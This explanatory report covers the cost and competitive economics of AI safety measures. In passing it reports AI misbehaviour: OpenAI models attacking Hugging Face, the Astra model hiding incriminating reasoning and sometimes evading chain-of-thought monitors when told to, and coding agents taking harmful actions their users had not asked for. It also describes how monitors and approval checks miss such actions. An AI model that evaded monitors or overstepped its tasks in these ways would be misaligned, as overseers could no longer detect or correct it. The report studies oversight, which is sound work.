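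When one of these filters flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic says that this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that in the remaining sessions Fable 5 performs as well as the version without these safeguards.

A user loses much less when a request goes to Opus 4.8 than when it is refused. The loss is only the difference between the two models' answers, which for a simple question may be nothing. But a filter that affects up to 5 percent of sessions reaches far more people than one that refuses one request in 2,000, even after accounting for sessions with many requests.

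Rerouting can also affect some users far more than the average suggests. If 3 percent of sessions were about biology and Anthropic rerouted only those, the average would be just 3 percent, but biologists would lose nearly everything that Fable 5 added to their work. Silicon Canals reported that within a day of the release, the filters were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. Biologists would then be better served by a rival's model that had no such filter and was even slightly better than Opus 4.8 at biology.

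Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal. It said it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." More precise filters would have taken longer to develop, so the company chose to make its product less useful to some customers rather than delay it for everyone. A developer worried about losing its lead will often make the same choice. Anthropic also planned to give some biomedical researchers access without the biology filters, which would help the people those filters hinder most.

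Another drawback for business customers was that Anthropic began keeping all their traffic with Fable 5 for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, but a company with confidential material may still object.

The cost per check has therefore fallen sharply, but more subjects need checking as models become more capable. The filter against distillation is unusual because Anthropic has a commercial reason to want it. It helps protect the company's lead by making the model harder for competitors to copy.

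### The cost of readable reasoning

Many of the most capable models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another program can read this text, called the chain of thought, and look for signs that the model is cheating or about to do something its user did not ask for. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that a policy researcher pointed out that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

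*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, measures how much this kind of monitoring reveals. Its score multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor detects by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detects 90 percent of misbehaviour and clears 95 percent of innocent cases scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

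A larger model can do more of its reasoning inside its network without writing it down, so a smaller model has to write more to reach the same answer, which gives a monitor more to read. OpenAI's researchers trained models with amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of a hundred and compared them at equal ability. They found that a company could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would be much easier to monitor, but it would need more computing power to run and would be slightly less capable than the large model would be with the same extra computing power.

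In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI calls this loss a monitorability tax and says that accepting it may become necessary. The experiment covered mathematics, science and programming, with one training run for each model size. It did not account for how much longer users would wait for an answer, which could matter more to them than a small loss of ability.

OpenAI also gives up a method of training. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company tries not to reward or penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such training might improve a model, but it could also teach the model to leave out whatever the company penalises. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from customers mainly for the same reason, but also to prevent distillation. This precaution too therefore had some commercial value.

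The largest sacrifice Pachocki mentions is that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which could mean holding back a whole model. He doesn't say what test result would lead OpenAI to do this.

### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

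OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Astra behaves better than Sol, and that most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors relied on the chain of thought, they may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour because its reasoning was harder to read. But monitors can also see a model's actions, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

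OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. The company says this has a "significant compute cost" but has published no figure, so outsiders cannot compare it with the cost of Anthropic's filters.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on the chain of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and OpenAI has to correct many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any. All three changes come with more capable and useful products, so keeping the reasoning readable will probably mean giving up more capability and usefulness with each generation, unless researchers find a way to reduce that tradeoff.

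Some model designs could greatly increase the extra computing power needed to keep reasoning readable. An ordinary reasoning model writes out each step, and that text goes back through the whole network to produce the next step. A looped transformer feeds the output of one part of the network straight back into the same part several times, without writing anything in between. Kahn reports that in studies, looped transformers matched the performance of ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A developer that kept the ordinary design would then need two to ten times as much computing power for the same result. By comparison, Anthropic's 2025 filters needed 1.24 times as much as running the model without them.

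OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra. Pachocki said that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning readable, and that monitoring would become harder for reasons unrelated to such designs. Several safety experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to distil, which would give companies a second reason to do so.

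Customers have been complaining about the price of frontier models, so a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose business to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on a precise, industry-wide technical standard, which would spread the cost across all developers.

Developers have at least agreed on the goal of keeping reasoning readable. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, published a joint paper that called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026). After the reports about Astra, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". As of September 2026, experts feared that rivals would enter such a race, but they did not point to a company that had abandoned readable reasoning to keep up.

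### Safety training with little loss of ability

Some safety measures add little overhead because they change what a model learns and add no check afterwards. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Alignment Pretraining*. Models learn from huge amounts of text, including stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that such text makes models more likely to behave badly, so they trained several from scratch to test this.

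Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For one version, about 1 percent of the training text was computer-written documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on those documents. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rates were 40 and 6 percent.

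The effect lasted through the later training that turns the model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant made from the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the assistant made from the model trained with the added documents. Average performance on seven common tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Developers wouldn't have to retrain an existing model from scratch, since most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last tenth of the basic training.

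Four points could still matter to a company whose rival is two points behind. A choice between two written options also may not predict what a large model does when it works alone for hours. But if the result holds for frontier models, this measure would add little to the cost of training and nothing to the cost of each answer.

### Why rarer errors make vigilance expensive

With human approval, a person reads what the AI proposes and approves or rejects it. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton. When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time reading work that is already correct, and they have little to gain from reading it carefully.

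Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out a general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*:

1. The AI makes an error with probability *p*.
2. The reviewer chooses an effort level *e*, which the employer can't observe. Effort costs the reviewer *c*(*e*) and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*).
3. The final result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).
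4. The employer pays an amount *R* for each correct result.

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *Rpq*′(*e*) and the cost of effort at the rate *c*′(*e*). The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

*Rpq*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), or *R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*pq*′(*e*)).

To keep effort at the same level when the error rate halves, the employer has to double the payment.

Suppose a careful check takes a minute, which the reviewer values at 50 cents, and catches every error. Approving without looking takes no effort and catches no errors. A missed error costs the employer $10,000. The reviewer checks only if *p* × *R* is at least 50 cents.

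| AI's error rate | What a check is worth to the employer | Payment needed per correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $5 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $500 |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a check is worth $10 to the employer and takes 50 cents' worth of effort, so it should be done. But the employer would have to pay $500 to be sure the reviewer did it, and so forgoes the check. Paying 50 cents for the minute of work doesn't help, because the reviewer could take the money and approve without looking. Fining the reviewer $500 for each missed error would create the right incentive, but the model doesn't allow negative pay, and few people would accept a job on those terms.

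Yin and colleagues proved that cleverer payment rules can't fully solve the problem as long as pay depends only on whether results are correct. This applies to random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers. The required payment might rise more slowly under such rules. Their lower bound for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. It only triples when the error rate *p* falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, but it grows without limit as errors become rarer.

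They also found that the employer can solve this problem by planting errors on purpose. If the employer inserts a known error into 5 percent of the items and pays $10 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × $10 = 50 cents per item. That is enough to make checking worthwhile, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The employer now pays about 50 cents per item instead of the $500 it would otherwise have had to pay. The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer has to prepare the planted errors and know the right answers.

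Companies that don't do this have less attractive options. Knowledge at Wharton says they can delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. It adds that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee because people know where to look.

The model assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Many people also take pride in their work or fear being blamed for a disaster, but Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for some systems, but a legal requirement does not by itself give the person overseeing the system a reason to pay attention.

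### How people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

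A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are safe. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they can be critical when deciding on something substantial. But many have stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

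Anthropic then paid for a study that tested people's attention directly. In the study, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks, and in each session one ordinary permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects, so the study may exaggerate how careless people are. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, and it is what one would expect if staying attentive takes effort and errors are rare.

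In the same study, Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. It too works in two stages, with the second re-examining whatever the first flags. In earlier tests at Anthropic, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4 percent but raised missed ones to 17 percent, an increase Anthropic accepted in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

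The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends human review for important changes to systems in use.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People may use the two modes for different kinds of work, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the automatic check.

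### Reviewing 400 actions a day

Careful human review of every action would be very slow. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to understand each one, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. If the agent has only one reviewer and must wait for approval each time, it can take only 96 actions in that day. Review then cuts the agent's output by about three quarters, and a rival that skips it gets about four times as much work from the same agent.

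Checking one in twenty of the day's 400 actions takes 100 minutes and leaves 380 unseen. If one of the 400 is harmful, a random sample has only a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling works better for problems that recur. If the agent does the same harmful thing once a day, the reviewer has about an even chance of finding it within two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51 percent). By then the agent has done it fourteen times, so sampling is a poor safeguard against anything irreversible.

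An automatic check can choose which actions a person reviews. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did, it would produce one or two false alarms in a day of 400 actions. A person could review these in under ten minutes, along with any dangerous actions the check caught. The remaining danger is from actions the check misses, which a person would find only by sampling the actions it allowed.

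### Safety measures that win customers

Oversight can also help a product compete, because unreliable agents drive customers away. *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated approving every action, but skipping permission requests altogether was too dangerous to allow. One engineer had started building his own automatic check but dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. He now uses auto mode for all of his own coding, often with three or four agents at once, but goes back to approving each action when his work affects other teams.

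According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode for a similar reason: its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass them entirely. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Users of auto mode on business plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Some of that difference may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first. Even so, these companies got more work out of an agent with a good automatic check than with constant human approval, and they would not have accepted an agent with no check.

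Anthropic evidently thinks safety attracts customers. It stopped charging most Claude Code users for the computing the check needs, and it advertised a safety comparison with a competitor. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to trick each of several agents into harmful actions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.8 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic check. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its check, which could change the result. Published tests like this give buyers some of the information that Askell and colleagues thought buyers lacked.

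These customers wanted protection for their own code, data and systems. The biology filters on Fable 5 protect the public from a possible attack, and the people whose questions they reroute get almost none of the benefit. Competition can therefore push a company both to build a better check on its coding agent and to narrow its biology filters. Anthropic has published how often its filters reroute requests, but not how many customers it lost to competitors as a result.

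## Companies that slow themselves

Anthropic's newest filters add less than 1 percent to the cost of running its models, but holding back a finished model or postponing the training of the next one can use up months of a developer's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that require less of them when rivals are careless. Even so, Anthropic slowed itself several times in 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

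### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, but only if it confirms that this has happened, announces the change publicly, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

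The clause makes sense for some dangers. If a rival's chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, anyone ChatGPT refuses can go to the rival, so the refusal protects almost nobody. This is the complete-overlap case from the five-developer example.

It makes less sense for dangers that each developer creates separately, such as losing control of its own model. Suppose a careless rival has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI has a 1 percent chance, for a total risk of 10.9 percent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its own risk was 5 percent, its risk would still be half the rival's, but the total would rise to 14.5 percent. Being safer than the worst developer is therefore a weak condition. The condition about overall risk is much stronger, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

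If every developer had such a clause and applied it loosely, one careless release could lower the whole industry's standards to those of the least careful developer, even if that developer's system never did any harm.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It groups the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, is for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons.

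Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before rewriting all of it. In 2023, it had promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards but without the promised detailed warning tests for Level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its Level 3 security standard. It reasoned that the danger at that level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. A footnote in the 2025 versions also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

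The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument combines the claims about competitive cost and the weakest link, since Anthropic expects caution to take careful developers out of the race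 and leave careless ones to decide the outcome. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the rewrite that had less to do with rivals. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards needed at later levels might also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

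Anthropic said it had put the Level 3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, so money was apparently not yet the main obstacle. It gave up the promise because of what it expected later levels to cost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put more weight on competition, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as PC Gamer reported.

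The AI blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and that some of them now give no weight to any laboratory's safety commitments. If so, rewriting the policy also hurt Anthropic. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm's promise to slow down makes its rivals slow down only if they believe it, and they will be less likely to believe a company that has already withdrawn one such promise.

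### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. These apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or would roughly double the pace of AI progress. The commitments depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
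- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

No promise to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor. In the race models, this is when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic may often be in such a race, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which case applies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities can prevent two firms from pacing even when both would prefer it.

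Anthropic also changed the threshold in July 2026, specifying that it would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up the company's research but overall progress stayed constant because something else was slowing it. The company argued that the trend might then continue without further acceleration.

Anthropic can still pause when its policy doesn't require it. Readers found the February rewrite unclear on this point, so Anthropic (2026) added a clarifying sentence in April. Being free to pause doesn't commit the company to pausing, but the steps it took later in the year all relied on that freedom.

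In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an article on recursive self-improvement. It supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries, all at or near the frontier, stopped on the same terms (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The newsletter Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because it would apply only if every rival did the same. The quoted condition is somewhat looser, since it requires several leading labs, rather than every rival, to stop. It is also closer to a proposal for an agreement than to a pledge about Anthropic's own conduct.

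Anthropic also wanted a credible way for laboratories to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't consider the article a genuine call to slow down and thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. A company that would prefer a joint pause and one that only wants to look responsible could both have written the same article, so what a company does before others agree to a pause is better evidence of its intentions.

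### Holding back finished models

Anthropic first delayed a release before it had a safety framework. In the summer of 2022, it finished training a chatbot called Claude and kept testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway. A less cautious company decided when the public got this technology, and Anthropic's restraint delayed it by a few months at most. Amodei later said he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut."

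In February 2026, Anthropic had another model ahead of the competition, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 77.8 percent on a difficult programming test, compared with 57.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). In April, Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure their systems. The public did not get a model of this class until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with stricter filters.

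In October, Amodei told a critic on X that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He gave no figure in months or dollars. A four-month delay would have left Anthropic two months to sell a clearly better model if rivals were six months behind, and no time if they were four months behind.

The delay hurt Anthropic's sales more than its technology. The company could use Mythos in its own research from February on, so its lead in capability didn't have to shrink while customers waited. But the lost revenue could still have slowed the company later by leaving less money for computing power.

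Safety may not have been the only motive. R&D World points out that Anthropic was short of computing power at the time and had just restricted how subscribers could use its existing models. If it couldn't have served Mythos to everyone in February, it gave up less by delaying than it seems. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" now meant "most powerful". If so, restricting the model was also a good way to advertise it.

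The day after Anthropic announced Mythos, Meta released Muse Spark, its first frontier model from a new research group. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark fourth, behind models that Mythos had already beaten on most tests, so Meta did not take over the lead that Anthropic was leaving unused. OpenAI was preparing a large new model and planned to limit a separate cybersecurity product to a small group of partners, much as Anthropic had done.

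By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. The delay could give defenders a few months to repair their software, but it couldn't keep the capability from attackers permanently. Attackers may have had it even during those months, since Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

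If the delay was meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, the least careful actor decided the outcome, because the capability spread as soon as one other developer had it. But a few months may have helped a lot if the aim was to repair the most important software first.

### Six weeks without a training run

On 30 November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want from it. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

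The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

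These fractions are probably upper limits. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, and a run that starts with better methods recovers some of the lost time. The company can also use the idle chips for experiments or for customers. The delay of Mythos largely did not affect Anthropic's lead in capability, but this delay can reduce it, because every later model that builds on the model from this run may also arrive later.

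Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement."

Google's releases don't show how rivals respond to restraint, because Anthropic first mentioned a training delay publicly in late October, and Google must have trained most or all of these models before that. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* notes that OpenAI also paused some training earlier in the year, after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was reacting to an incident, while Anthropic says it acted before one.

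### What a waiting period costs

Amodei's essay also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend the period. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop each new model from immediately speeding up the creation of the next and give people time to study the new model first.

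Research doesn't stop during the wait, because the previous model keeps working. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the old model gets through as much research as the new one would in *w*/*k* days, so the developer loses

*w* − *w*/*k* = *w*(1 − 1/*k*)

days of progress at the new speed.

| Speed-up from the new model (*k*) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
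|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

However good the new model is, the loss can't exceed the length of the wait.

Nobody has published a value of *k* for a single model, but the research organisation METR has made a related estimate. After studying Anthropic from the inside, it reported in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If two generations of models had produced all of the speed-up, each would have made research about 1.4 times as fast (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2). A 14-day wait would then set the company back about 4 days, and a 90-day wait about 26. METR's range gives 2 to 6 days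 for the shorter wait and 11 to 38 for the longer one.

A developer that waits 14 days would therefore give up very little at first. If *k* = 1.5 and it starts three months ahead of a rival that doesn't wait, it would lose its lead after about 19 generations of models, or after three if it waits 90 days.

The formula leaves out compounding, which matters more the closer AI comes to building its own successors. Suppose each new generation takes 180 days of research at the old model's speed, and each new model multiplies the speed by 1.5. Two developers finish the same model on the same day. The first uses each new model in its research immediately and completes its next three models after 120, 200 and 253 days. The second keeps using the previous model for 14 days each time and completes its third after 267 days, only two weeks later. With a 90-day wait, it would complete its third after 340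 days, by which time the first developer would have completed seven.

This example is extreme because it assumes that only research takes time. Real developers also need to run experiments, train the model and build data centres, and none of that speeds up by half with every generation. But the example shows when waiting becomes a serious disadvantage for a company whose competitors don't wait. While AI helps only moderately with research, a company that waits loses little ground, though the delay also prevents little. If AI could build its successors quickly, the same rule would effectively slow development, and a company that followed it alone would soon be far behind.

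A common rule would avoid this, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers. If American companies lost 30 days per generation, Chinese developers would close a gap of 6 to 12 months in 6 to 12 generations, or fewer if the gains compound.

The formula also leaves out some savings. A developer can use the wait to run safety tests that would have taken time anyway, and it can save the hardest research tasks for the new model. The rule limits Anthropic's use of the model in research but doesn't prevent it from selling the model. Above all, people may find a flaw that the model would otherwise have passed on to its successor, and finding it early could save more time than the wait takes. Anthropic has warned investors that such inherited flaws could be hard to detect or repair, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

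Anthropic has only partly explained why its own waiting period is 14 days when it recommends 60 to 90. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the period and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting on the next generation. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* described the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The arithmetic supports the point about competitors, since with *k* = 1.5 a company loses 20 to 30 days per generation under the longer wait, instead of 5.

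### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81 billion. American law requires a company to file a description of the risks for investors before such a sale. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in a draft of the filing, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a continuous series of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development."

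In the public version of the filing, from 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect the model from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The dates fit if the filing referred to a decision about a future training run.

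According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also described the opposite risk in the filing, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents and new regulation. An accident at another company could also hurt Anthropic by damaging the whole industry's reputation, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in its rivals' safety.

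In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. A 14-day wait is compatible with the plan because it adds little delay.

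Companies list every conceivable problem in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that safety could reduce sales doesn't show that it has. A few signs suggest that it did. Amodei wrote in October that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards against it to win customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing for the company. He mainly blamed models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, but also mentioned Anthropic's rule that it retains customers' data from Fable 5.

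Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but nobody can tell how much the essay contributed, because the stock was due to join a group of widely followed indexes at the end of that day, which forces some funds to buy it. Shareholders have little power to stop such delays, since a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters. The company also held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. A smaller developer with impatient investors would find it harder to delay for six weeks.

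### The race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of why slowing itself might help even if it can't control its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a safety practice is feasible, and competition for employees, customers and good publicity then pushes others to adopt it. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

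Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. METR had proposed the idea first and governments were already working on similar policies, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. But Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, which probably made it harder for the others to say it couldn't be done.

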